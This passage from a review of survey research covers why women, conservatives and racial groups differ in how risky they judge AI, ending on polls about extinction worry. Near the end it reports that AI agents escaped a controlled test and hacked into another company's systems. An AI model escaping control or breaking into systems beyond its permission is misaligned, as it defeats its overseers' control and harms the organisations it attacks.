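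*Gender differences in optimism, loss aversion and attitudes towards risk* (Dawson, 2023), which uses British data, treats a person's assessment of a risk as a combination of how likely they think a bad outcome is and how painful they expect it to be. The experiment told everyone the likelihood, so the difference between men and women must have come mostly from how they felt about the outcome, unless some participants didn't believe the figure. Ordinary polls don't give the odds, so men's answers could also reflect greater optimism.

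### Knowledge and use

Women report knowing less about AI than men do, and Fortune cites research from Stanford, Harvard and Berkeley that found women less familiar with AI tools and less persistent when using them. In an Italian survey, this difference was larger than the difference in worry.

In *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, Russo, Romano and colleagues (2025) gave 335 adults an online questionnaire that included a 21-item scale of AI anxiety, which they define as fear and apprehension towards AI. The last column of the table is calculated from their published averages and standard deviations.

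| Measure | Men | Women | Size of the gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI anxiety (1–7) | 3.52 | 4.00 | 0.41 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1–5) | 3.40 | 2.97 | 0.57 |
| Use of AI (1–7) | 4.37 | 3.21 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated knowledge of AI (1–7) | 4.17 | 2.99 | 0.77 |

People who thought they knew more about AI were less anxious, with a correlation of −0.38. Being a woman correlated with anxiety at about 0.20, but this falls to an estimated 0.08 after allowing for self-rated knowledge, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Self-rated knowledge could therefore account for more than half of the anxiety gap between women and men in this survey.

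But the anxiety scale is partly about learning and using AI. One item is "Learning how an AI technique/product works makes me anxious." A person who feels ignorant about AI is likely to agree with that, whether or not they think AI is dangerous. For the knowledge question, people rated how well informed they felt, so a confident man and a modest woman who knew equally little could have given different answers.

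The sample is also narrow. Russo and colleagues recruited people who were easy to reach and willing to take part. Of the participants, 98% were Italian and almost half had no job, and their average age was 30. The survey is reasonable evidence that young Italians who feel ignorant about AI also tend to feel anxious about it, but it can't be used to estimate how large either gap is among Italians in general, let alone elsewhere.

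Russo and colleagues also found that more anxious people were less positive about AI, and that this link was about twice as strong in men (−0.27 points on the attitude scale for each point of anxiety) as in women (−0.13). In their model, women with a low anxiety score of 2 were about 0.45 points less positive than men with the same score, but there was no gap at a score of 5. Reducing women's anxiety might therefore not make them like AI as much as men do.

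*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) reports more mixed results from a larger survey. The researchers, who work at Sakarya University in Turkey, measured nine attitudes among 1,151 adults on a scale from 1 to 5. Men and women did not differ significantly in general AI anxiety. Women scored higher on "technoparanoia", the fear of surveillance and misuse (3.49 against 3.27), but they were also more eager to learn about AI. Men were more uncomfortable interacting with AI (2.91 against 2.70). These three differences were small (*d* of about 0.2) but remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

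Uğur and Dursun also found that people who used AI had more general anxiety about it than people who didn't (3.82 against 3.60), but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, marital status and employment. Using AI may have made some people more aware of its problems, or people who already thought about AI a lot may have been more likely both to try it and to worry. With or without the adjustment, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that women would worry less if they used AI more.

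Technical training doesn't remove the gap either. In *Artificial intelligence anxiety, digital well-being, and future career concerns*, a survey of engineering and information technology students in Jordan, sex accounted for about 5% of the variance in AI anxiety, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.45. That is at least as large as the gap in Italy. The Jordanian women may still have felt less secure than the men about finding work, since the two groups differed by about as much on career concerns.

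So the evidence that knowledge matters is strongest for unease about dealing with AI, and weaker for the belief that AI is dangerous.

### Expected benefit

Most surveys that find a gender gap in the perceived risk of AI ask people to compare risks with benefits. A woman who sees the same dangers as a man but fewer benefits will be more inclined to agree that the risks outweigh the benefits. The half-point gap in Magistro's survey could therefore come partly or even mainly from different views of the benefits.

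People's answers in their own words support this. According to Northeastern Global News, women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what the benefits of AI were, and 2 to 3 points more likely to say they were unsure or that there were none. Men more often mentioned efficiency, productivity and advances in medicine and science. In Pew's survey, too, men and women differed more over the benefits they expected than over the harm.

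Women may be right to expect less benefit from AI than men do. Euronews (2026) reports that women make up less than a quarter of AI professionals worldwide, so fewer of them will earn the industry's salaries. If AI mostly benefits people who already work in technology, women's lower expectations are sensible, and fear or caution isn't needed to explain them.

The job-gain experiment fits this account about as well as it fits risk aversion. Women supported AI as much as men did once the researchers guaranteed a benefit, as we would expect if women normally doubt the benefits will arrive.

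It is less clear whether low expected benefit makes people worry. People often see no use for a product without being alarmed by it. Kahan's idea that one general feeling underlies most answers about a hazard would link the two, since a person who sees nothing good in AI would also tend to rate it as dangerous. But low expected benefit explains why fewer women are enthusiastic about AI better than it explains why more women are "very concerned" about it.

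### Concern for harm to others

In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) argue that women hold back from AI partly because they give more weight to the damage it may do to society. The researchers consider this caution a reasonable response to known problems and object to the assumption that men's behaviour is the standard women should meet.

Stephany and Duszynski used data from the Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker, a British government survey designed to represent the adult population. It had 4,225 respondents in 2023 and 4,947 different respondents in 2024. They built a risk index from four yes-or-no items on whether a person saw AI as a risk to mental health, the environment, data privacy or jobs. The index runs from 0 to 1 and averages about 0.20, so most people named at most one of the four risks.

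The next table gives figures for 2024. The first two columns of numbers are calculated from the sizes of the groups in the paper. The last two give the share who used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week.

| Risk named | Women naming it | Men naming it | Weekly use among these women | Weekly use among these men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40% | 36% | 12% | 19% |
| Data privacy | 23% | 26% | 12% | 21% |
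| Mental health | 11% | 9% | 14% | 33% |
| Environment | 8% | 9% | 19% | 28% |
| All respondents | – | – | 15% | 20% |

Women named jobs and mental health somewhat more often than men, and men named privacy and the environment somewhat more often than women. Averaged over the four items, both sexes score about 0.20. This fits poorly with the idea that women worry more because they are more concerned about society, since women should then have named more of these risks. However, the items are crude because they don't measure how strongly people feel about the risks they name.

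Stephany and Duszynski argue mainly that these concerns influence women's behaviour more than men's. To test this, they used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict who used AI every week. They built separate models for men and women in three age groups and ranked the traits by how much each contributed to the predictions.

| Age | Rank of the risk index for women | Rank of the risk index for men |
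|---|---|---|
| 18–35 | 2nd | 5th |
| 36–50 | 1st | 1st |
| 51 and over | 1st | 2nd |

The risk index mattered more for women, most clearly among the young, but the models weren't very accurate. Given one weekly user and one person who wasn't, they would pick out the weekly user 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The risk index supplied 9% to 20% of the models' predictive information. A trait's rank also doesn't show whether people with that trait use AI more or less.

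Stephany and Duszynski stress that the gender gap in use is especially wide among people who worry about AI and mental health. But the women in that group used AI about as much as other women did (14% against 15%), while the men used it far more than other men (33% against 20%). The wide gap therefore reflects the men's heavy use rather than women avoiding AI. Heavy use may have led some of those men to think about mental health. Jobs and privacy fit the paper's argument better, since women who named either risk used AI less than women in general.

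The paper reports a gap of 45.7 points among people who both worry about mental health and consider themselves knowledgeable about AI. This probably overstates the real difference, because it is the largest of many gaps between small subgroups, some of which may have had little more than 50 members.

Stephany and Duszynski also tried to see what happens when attitudes change. The tracker questions new people each year, so they built a synthetic panel. They matched each respondent from 2023 with people of the same sex and similar age, education and occupation from 2024, and treated them as if they were the same person. They then looked at the matches in which the 2024 respondent was more optimistic about AI's effect on society, or had better digital skills, than the 2023 respondent.

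| Adults aged 18–35 | Women using AI | Men using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Higher optimism in 2024 | 14% → 34% | 22% → 38% |
| Better digital skills in 2024 | 18% → 31% | 19% → 46% |

Among matches with higher optimism, use rose by a similar amount for women (20 points) and men (16 points). Only the women's rise was statistically significant, but that isn't enough to show that optimism matters more for women. The difference was larger for digital skills, with a rise of 13 points for women and 27 for men, and only the men's rise was significant.

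A synthetic panel can show that, among people of similar background, the more optimistic ones use AI more, but not that anyone became more optimistic or that becoming so would lead them to use AI. For example, the researchers might match a 30-year-old teacher from 2023 with one from 2024 who loves gadgets, which could explain both her greater optimism about AI and her greater likelihood of using it. Stephany and Duszynski say the comparison doesn't establish cause.

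### Worry and low use at the same time

Apart from the job-gain experiment, all this evidence comes from people who reported their worry and its supposed causes in the same questionnaire. This is only a moderate problem for risk aversion, because fear of AI is unlikely to make someone refuse a bet on $2,000, although a generally anxious person might be wary of both.

It is hard to tell whether women worry more about AI because they know and use it less, or whether the worry keeps them from using it. Russo and colleagues suggest that women's limited experience of AI makes it seem more complicated, which lowers their opinion of it. Stephany and Duszynski see low use as a result of worry. *Factors Associated with AI Use in a Norwegian Sample* also lists anxiety among the possible reasons why fewer women use AI. Both explanations could be true, because a woman who avoids chatbots out of distrust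 doesn't find out what they do well and so has no reason to change her mind.

This kind of loop undermines the calculation from the Italian data, in which knowledge seemed to account for more than half of the anxiety gap. If anxiety had caused the lack of knowledge, the figures would look the same. To tell which causes which, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly, or give a random half of a group access to AI and some training and see whether their worry fell.

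Education has a similar weakness as a measure of exposure. People with degrees may see less risk in AI because their jobs are safer, but they may also be richer, better informed or more trusting of institutions. Their jobs may not even be safer from generative AI, which can write, summarise and code. Hedrih (2026) points out in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* that attitudes may also change as people gain experience of AI, and Magistro's respondents answered only a year after the release of ChatGPT.

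### What each cause predicts about extinction

Men and women face different risks of losing their jobs to AI because they tend to do different work, such as engineering or secretarial work, but they face almost the same risk from human extinction. So if women worry more about AI because it is more likely to harm them, the gender gap should nearly disappear when people are asked about extinction.

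The other causes lead to different predictions depending on whether a survey asks people how likely extinction is or how they feel about it.

| Cause | Estimated chance of extinction | Worry about extinction, or willingness to risk it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | No gap | Women more worried and less willing |
| Risk exposure | No gap | No gap |
| Knowledge and use | More women answer "don't know", but estimates could differ in either direction | Women more worried, if unfamiliar technology is frightening |
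| Expected benefit | No gap | Women less willing, though not necessarily more worried |
| Concern for harm to others | No gap | Women more worried |

Risk aversion affects whether people would accept a given chance of disaster, and concern for others affects how terrible the disaster seems, but neither affects how likely people think it is. If women do give higher probabilities than men, the cause may instead be that men are more optimistic or, as Kahan's account implies, that one general feeling about AI influences all of a person's answers.

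The equal-exposure argument has limits. A disaster that some people survived, such as an economic collapse or a loss of control over essential services, could hurt poorer people more. People may also answer a question about everyone by thinking of their own situation, as some respondents in the 1994 survey by Flynn and colleagues may have done. A gender gap on extinction would therefore show that some cause other than exposure was probably involved, but it would not prove that exposure is irrelevant.

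Women can worry more than men about a hazard even when there is no obvious difference in exposure. Mobile phones and their masts produce radio-frequency electromagnetic fields (RF-EMF), and men and women living in the same street presumably receive much the same amount from a mast. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, a survey of about 2,170 people, found that women saw more risk than men. When the question supposed that nobody took any precautions, the gap (*d*) was 0.29 in Germany and 0.42 in Greece, about as large as the American gap in concern about AI.

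Uğur and Dursun's survey has the closest equivalent for AI, a three-item scale of fear that AI will act against human control. Women averaged 3.10 and men 2.95, a small difference (*d* ≈ 0.12) that was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Men scored slightly higher on fear of losing jobs to AI (2.95 against 2.83), but that difference also lost significance after correction. American polls find the opposite pattern on jobs, so the sample may be unusual, and its small gap on loss of control is weak evidence about other countries.

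## Worldview, politics and race in attitudes to AI

Risk aversion and low expected benefit may explain part of the gap between men and women in worry about AI, but Kahan would look for the cause in people's values. If his account of the white male effect applies to AI, worldviews should predict how dangerous people think AI is, and the gap between men and women should be widest among people who are both hierarchical and individualist.

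### What cultural theory predicts for AI

AI could threaten any of cultural theory's four ways of life, and it could also serve most of them.

| Worldview | Reason to fear AI | Reason to welcome AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | It upsets established jobs and authority and blurs the line between people and machines | It helps the police, the army and officials to keep order |
| Egalitarian | It gives a few companies more wealth and power, and it can discriminate against minorities | It could apply the same rules to everyone, without a prejudiced official |
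| Individualist | It lets the state watch and control people | It is a product of free enterprise that widens choice and cuts costs |
| Fatalist | It is one more thing that other people decide | None in particular |

To test the theory fairly, a researcher would have to choose one reading of AI in advance. At least three are plausible:

- If people see AI as another industrial technology, like nuclear power, hierarchical individualists should see the least risk in it and egalitarian communitarians the most.
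- If they see it as an upheaval in work and authority, hierarchical communitarians should be the most worried.
- If they see it as a tool of state surveillance, individualists should worry more than communitarians.

All three readings could be right for different uses of AI. Someone may fear facial recognition cameras but welcome a program that reads medical scans. A survey that asked about AI in general would then mix opposite reactions and show little difference between worldviews, even if people's values strongly affected their view of each use.

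### Two studies from before ChatGPT

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, measured worldviews directly. In April and May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just taken a graduate course on AI in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. They measured individualism and egalitarianism with four items each, adapted from Kahan's scales. They also measured general risk aversion and techno-scepticism, a distrust of new technology and its developers.

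Respondents then said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported using it, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it. They answered these questions about AI in general and about particular uses, such as predictive policing, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, after reading a short argument for and against each use.

The researchers analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, a set of regression equations estimated together. In their model, background traits (such as age, sex, race, income and political orientation) and the four values influence how much benefit people see in AI. The traits, values and perceived benefit all influence support for using and governing AI. To find out how much the values contribute, the researchers refitted the model without the direct links from values to the five answers.

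| Answer about AI in general | Variance explained without the values | Variance explained with the values |
|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 13% | 27% |
| It will benefit society | 11% | 26% |
| Support for its use | 46% | 47% |
| Support for careful management | 9% | 24% |
| Support for government regulation | 8% | 20% |

Adding the values hardly improves the prediction of support for use, because perceived benefit, which is in both versions of the model, already predicts it well. For the other answers, the values add between 12 and 15 percentage points, far more than the 5% that Sjöberg found in his review of European risk surveys. But one of the four values, techno-scepticism, includes the item "I am worried about where all this technology is leading". This overlaps with the questions about AI, so not all of the improvement can count as evidence for Douglas's or Kahan's theory.

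Techno-sceptics were less supportive of using AI, and individualists were more supportive, as they are of most technologies. Egalitarians were also more supportive, although they usually see more danger in new technologies than other people do. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that the public may expect automated systems to weaken the hierarchies that egalitarians dislike. If so, people in 2021 saw AI differently from technologies such as nuclear power.

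Risk-averse people were also more supportive of AI. This seems to conflict with Magistro and her co-authors' finding that cautious women see more risk in it, but the two studies control for different things. In O'Shaughnessy's public sample, people who disliked risk tended to be techno-sceptical, so once the model controls for techno-scepticism, the remaining variation in risk aversion may have little to do with fear of technology.

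The survey's wording may also help explain these surprising results. The researchers had found in pilot surveys that Kahan's negatively worded items worked poorly, so they kept only items worded in one direction. Respondents who tend to agree with any statement would score high on individualism, egalitarianism and risk aversion, and might also express support for AI. There is some evidence that careless answers affected the scales. Egalitarians should score low on individualism, but this negative link was much weaker among the public than among the students. When the researchers dropped the least attentive respondents, it moved close to the students' level. They report that this changed most other results only slightly, so inattention can't be the whole explanation, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the finding that egalitarians were enthusiastic about AI.

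Support also depended on what the AI was used for. Older and more conservative people were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of its use in predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Egalitarian members of the public favoured AI weapons more than other people did, but egalitarian students favoured them less than other students did. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues think the campaign against such weapons may have reached people in computing but not the public. This fits Kahan's idea that people must learn what a technology stands for before their values can affect whether they fear it. But the comparison was exploratory, and the student sample was small.

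These answers concern benefit and support, but Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, asked directly about danger. They expected conservatives to be more worried about AI because psychologists have found them more sensitive than liberals to threat and uncertainty. Liberals are more worried than conservatives about climate change and nuclear power.

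The first study had 400 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They all read about AI's abilities and two dangers: that it could put many people out of work, and that it might become more intelligent than humans and decide to hurt them. They then rated how risky it was to rely on AI, from 0 to 100. The table shows the link between social conservatism and these ratings, in standard deviations, after controlling for age, sex, education and income.

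| Use of AI | Link between conservatism and perceived risk | Variance explained by conservatism alone | Women's rating minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 0.22 | 5% | 10 points |
| Medical diagnosis and treatment | 0.14 | 2% | 11 points |
| AI in general | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.1% | 7 points |

Conservatives saw more risk in the two specific uses, though the links were modest. For AI in general, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance, and a survey of 400 people can't reliably detect a correlation below about 0.1. The difference between women and men was significant in all three rows.

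Conservatives were still less comfortable than liberals about relying on AI in general. In Castelo and Ward's analysis, about two-thirds of that difference did not come from seeing AI as risky. A person's discomfort with AI may therefore reveal little about how dangerous they think it is, and a poll on one can't be used to measure the other.

Both studies predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The definition of AI in the 2021 survey mentioned identifying people in photographs, blocking spam and predicting what shoppers would buy. The results show how Americans saw AI before most of them had talked to a chatbot, but they are not a guide to who fears it now.

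### Party and ideology since 2024

By August 2024 most Americans were worried about AI, whatever their politics. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) analyses answers that 5,255 adults gave to the Pew Research Center that month. Six questions covered concern about particular harms, such as impersonation, bias and job losses, and three covered excitement about AI, trust in it and the need for regulation.

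The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into types by their pattern of answers. A model with four types fitted the data best.

| Type | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29% | "Extremely concerned" about all six harms |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 43% | "Very concerned" about all six, and in favour of more regulation |
| Moderate Skeptics | 18% | "Somewhat concerned", with many unsure about trust and regulation |
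| AI Ambivalent | 11% | Often unconcerned, and more excited than the others |

They then estimated how personal traits changed the odds of being one type rather than another. There were 29 people in Extreme Alarm for every 43 Concerned Pragmatists, so the odds of being in the first group rather than the second were 29 divided by 43, or about 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.20 means that one group's odds are 1.2 times another's.

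Republicans had higher odds than Democrats of being in Extreme Alarm rather than among the Concerned Pragmatists, with an odds ratio of 1.20. But conservatives had lower odds than liberals: each step along a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative multiplied them by 0.90. For a typical conservative Republican and a typical liberal Democrat, two steps apart on that scale, the two effects almost cancel out:

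1.20 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.97

So the two have nearly the same odds of being extremely alarmed. Separate analyses of Republicans and Democrats also found very similar types of people in each party. All ten background traits together did little to predict a person's type, scoring 0.025 on a measure of fit with a maximum of 1.

Rafe and colleagues claim some support for cultural theory because the people most worried about AI also saw speeding, drink-driving and phone use at the wheel as more serious problems. They take this as a sign that one worldview shaped both sets of answers. However, the Pew survey did not ask about worldviews. Sjöberg's results suggest that people who tend to see most things as dangerous would produce the same pattern without sharing any view of how society should work.

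A later survey found even less difference between the parties. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, give the answers of 2,519 adults who completed an online questionnaire between 7 and 16 October 2025. This is the share who thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society:

| Group | Share |
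|---|---|
| Democrats | 48.7% |
| Independents | 49.5% |
| Republicans | 47.0% |
| Men | 45.1% |
| Women | 51.0% |
| Aged 18 to 25 | 57.4% |
| Aged 65 and over | 44.1% |
| High school education or less | 48.3% |
| Four-year degree or more | 48.1% |

Democrats and Republicans differed by less than 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Women and men differed by about 6 points, which is probably a real difference but a small one, and the youngest and oldest adults differed by 13.

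Republicans saw AI as neither safer nor more dangerous than Democrats did, but they were less willing to have the government fund it. About 45% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats supported federal funding for AI research. The gap was smaller for industry funding, which 53% and 57% supported. Similarly, in 2021 conservatives were more hesitant about AI but less keen on regulating it, so a person's opinion of AI policy is a poor guide to how much danger they see.

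Some fears that a cultural theorist might expect mainly from hierarchists are now very common. In the Wisconsin survey, 64% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that AI would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not, and 59% that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. Douglas's work on taboo concerned this kind of unease about broken boundaries. So many people agreed that the worry can't be confined to one worldview. Hierarchists may feel it more strongly, but the survey did not include worldview scales to check this.

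*What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, also found that politics made little difference. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems, from poor-quality AI content to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in almost every field. Women were slightly more concerned than men on average. Neither general, fiscal nor social conservatism predicted a person's average concern, and the twelve traits in the analysis together explained only 8% of the variance.

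But conservatives were less worried about two of the 16 problems: inequality caused by AI (correlation −0.22) and bias and discrimination (−0.16). If Douglas was right, egalitarians should notice these dangers first. Both links are weak, and the second is less certain because Travis M. ran so many comparisons that a few would look significant by chance. Conservatism had no clear link with concern about superintelligence or about handing control to AI. This is weak evidence that politics does not yet shape the fears most closely tied to catastrophe, because the survey measured worry, not how likely people thought a disaster was.

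### Left and right in Britain

*How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), part of the long-running British Social Attitudes survey series, found clearer political differences by asking about particular uses of AI. Respondents rated how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses, and the researchers subtracted each person's concern score from their benefit score, giving a result between −3 and +3. They then compared the most left-wing third of the sample with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian, meaning those with the strongest preference for authority and social order.

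| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Judging loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Deciding welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
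| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Right-wing people were more positive than left-wing people about every use of AI except driverless cars. In the United States in 2021, by contrast, conservatives were the more hesitant group. The left and right differed mostly in how concerned they were. Similar shares thought mental health chatbots beneficial (36% of the left and 35% of the right), but 68% of the left were concerned about them, compared with 59% of the right.

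People on the left and right also differed in how often they raised particular concerns. On facial recognition, 63% of the left feared false accusations, compared with 45% of the right. On welfare decisions, 23% of the left and 8% of the right worried about discrimination. The left was 9 to 18 percentage points more likely to worry about job losses for all seven uses where respondents could choose that concern.

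The survey's closest measure of hierarchy is its libertarian–authoritarian scale. Authoritarians were much more positive than libertarians about AI used by the police and the welfare office, but more negative about driverless cars, which suggests that they judge AI by its effect on public order. An average over all eight uses would hide these differences. Most of the political differences remained significant in a regression that controlled for age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills, but Sippy and colleagues describe the links as fairly weak.

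The researchers had expected the left to want more regulation than the right, but found only a small difference. Laws and regulations would make 76% of people on the left and 70% on the right more comfortable with AI, as well as 77% of libertarians and 67% of authoritarians. In Britain, people with opposite politics disagree about which uses of AI are dangerous, but most want the law to control it.

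### Signs of a partisan divide

*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* makes the strongest claim that AI is becoming a partisan issue. Borwein, Magistro and three co-authors, the team behind the job-gain experiment, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians. They asked who would win and lose from AI rather than how dangerous it was. The questions included whether AI would raise or lower prices and whether it would replace workers or make them more productive. Latent class analysis again produced four types of respondent. A significant part of the public thought AI would harm consumers and make workers' skills redundant.

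People who held this bleak view preferred policies that delay job losses to those that help workers adapt. The researchers conclude that such beliefs are already "polarizing voters along existing partisan lines". Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that the study was published in Public Opinion Quarterly. He describes voters as sorting themselves into opposing camps, but he doesn't say which party's voters fear AI more or by how much.

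This conclusion may be compatible with the Wisconsin survey, although the two seem to conflict. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could think AI very risky while disagreeing about who will pay for it and what the government should do. A voter who expects companies to keep the gains and a voter who expects the state to waste its subsidies could both answer "very risky". Party would then predict little about perceived danger and more about blame and remedies.

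The same researchers' other work also gives mixed evidence. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues) uses a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario to measure how much each one matters. A summary of the paper on the website PoliSciData mentions an "emerging partisan divide" in the United States and suggests that people care about AI's effect on prices as well as on jobs. But according to Northeastern University, where Magistro works, Americans and Canadians of all parties prefer retraining to other government responses to AI-related job losses. If voters agree on the remedy, party leaders have less disagreement to exploit, at least on jobs.

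General hostility to AI is too widespread to belong to one party. In a survey of American voters for the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, 71% described AI negatively, with 36% calling it "a big threat" and 35% "concerning", while 21% found it "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". In May 2026, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* described dislike of AI as spanning generations and political parties.

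According to Kahan, people divide over a risk when a position on it becomes a badge of group membership. Party leaders are well placed to make a position into such a badge, but it is not yet known whether the positions they have taken in 2026 have begun to do so. The Wisconsin survey predates that year, and the Axios report describes only one moment. To find out whether leaders are dividing voters, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after the leaders took sides. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* states that no dataset yet tracks people's beliefs about AI at work over time. The foundation is funding Magistro to run four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months. These could show whether the views of the parties' supporters are diverging, but not, by themselves, whether party leaders are the cause.

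A partisan divide could also open without any change in average worry, if Democrats grew more afraid of AI and Republicans less. A flat trend in polls of the whole public therefore doesn't prove that AI remains non-partisan, and only separate figures for each party can show whether it does.

### Worry about AI by race

AI would show a white male effect only if white men worried about it less than both white women and men of other races. American polls give good evidence that men in general worry less than women, but not that white men worry less than men of other races.

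In the Pew data, Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to be extremely alarmed, with an odds ratio of 1.40 after controlling for party, ideology, income and education. Rafe and colleagues describe this as "40% more likely", which overstates the difference. If white Americans had 29 people in Extreme Alarm for every 43 Concerned Pragmatists, Black Americans would have about 41.

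Hispanic respondents had higher odds than white respondents of being in the least worried type (odds ratio 1.64), as did people in the small "other race" category (2.62). The difference between men and women was also concentrated in this type. Men had about twice women's odds of being in it, but only slightly lower odds of being extremely alarmed, and that difference was not significant. Similarly, in the 1994 survey by Flynn and colleagues, a minority of very unworried white men did much to lower the average for all white men.

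The next table gives the odds ratios that the model implies for each group, calculated by multiplying the published odds ratios for sex and race. Each figure compares the group with white women, with being a Concerned Pragmatist as the alternative outcome.

| Group | Odds of being in the least worried type | Odds of being in Extreme Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White men | 1.96 | 0.90 |
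| Black women | 1.28 | 1.40 |
| Black men | 2.51 | 1.26 |
| Hispanic women | 1.64 | 1.02 |
| Hispanic men | 3.21 | 0.92 |

White men don't stand out in the model. Hispanic men and Black men are more likely than white men to fall into the least worried type, although the figure for Black respondents in that type could be due to chance. Black men also have higher odds than white men of being extremely alarmed, so the model predicts more of them at both extremes. But the researchers entered sex and race as separate terms, which assumes that sex makes the same difference in every racial group. A true white male effect is an interaction between sex and race, so this model could not have detected one.

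Race seems to matter more when people can see how a use of AI would affect them. In the British survey, 57% of Black respondents were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public. This worry has a plausible basis, since researchers have shown that such systems can be biased against people from ethnic minorities. Black and Asian respondents were also more likely than others to see benefits in large language models and mental health chatbots. Greater vulnerability to one particular use would explain both results better than a general fear of technology. Satterfield and colleagues made a similar argument about environmental hazards in the United States.

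A single question about AI is a poor way to compare racial groups, because people's views can depend on how AI is used. Someone who fears wrongful arrest because of a computer's mistake may be happy to have a computer check a scan for cancer, and we learn little about either view from an average of the two answers.

### Sex, race and worldview together

To repeat Kahan's 2004 test of the white male effect for AI, researchers would need to ask people about their sex, race and worldview and how dangerous they think AI is, then test whether the gap between men's and women's answers on danger changes with race and worldview.

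None of the studies of AI described above did this:

- O’Shaughnessy and colleagues recorded sex, race, individualism and egalitarianism, but their model did not test interactions.
- Rafe and colleagues had sex, race, party and ideology, but no worldview scales.
- Sippy and colleagues included ethnicity and two political scales in their regression, but not sex.
- Eom and colleagues report the answers by sex and by party separately, and not by race.
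- Travis M. tested sex and conservatism but not race, as did Castelo and Ward in their first study.

These surveys can't show whether the gender gap in worry about AI comes from people with particular values, though other researchers may have tested this. The lack of difference between the parties doesn't settle the question either. If hierarchical men worried less than other men, and hierarchical women worried more than other women, conservatives and liberals could have the same average worry while the gap between men and women was much wider among conservatives.

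Suppose the gap between white women and white men is 0.5 standard deviations among hierarchical individualists and 0.2 among egalitarian communitarians, roughly the size of the differences Kahan found for environmental risks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.3 difference between the two gaps, researchers would need about 350 white men and 350 white women in each camp, or 1,400 people in all. O'Shaughnessy's public sample of 3,524 adults may have been nearly large enough. About 75% were white, and if a quarter of those white adults fell into each camp, each would have around 330 men and 330 women.

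To include Black respondents on the same terms, a pollster would have to recruit many more of them than a representative sample contains. About 13% of that sample, or roughly 460 people, were Black, so each combination of sex and worldview would average fewer than 60. If Kahan's survey is a guide, some groups would be much smaller, because only about a tenth of its Black respondents were hierarchical individualists. Even a survey of 1,000 Black respondents might include only about 100 hierarchical individualists, too few to measure the gap between the men and women among them precisely.

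## Public judgments of AI catastrophe

American women worry more than men about AI in general, while Democrats and Republicans worry about equally. Judgments of AI catastrophe (extinction, loss of human control or a comparable disaster) seem to follow a different pattern. The surveys that compare men and women on catastrophe find little or no gap, and by September 2026 left-wing voters saw somewhat more danger than right-wing voters. A group can also differ from others in how much it worries about a catastrophe but not in how likely it thinks one is or what it wants done about it.

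### Worry about extinction and loss of control

Several pollsters surveyed Americans in September 2026, soon after alarming news about AI. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In September, a researcher at its rival Anthropic publicly quit because he feared AI could wipe out humanity.

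In a survey that Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents harming it on their own.

Quinnipiac's total of 73% is well above YouGov's earlier results, but some of the rise probably comes from the wording. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race", and 46% of the 20,810 adults who answered in April 2023 were concerned. YouGov (2023) got 43% in November of that year, and MarketingProfs reports that a YouGov survey in late 2024 got 36%. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems could potentially threaten human survival, which is easier to be concerned about.

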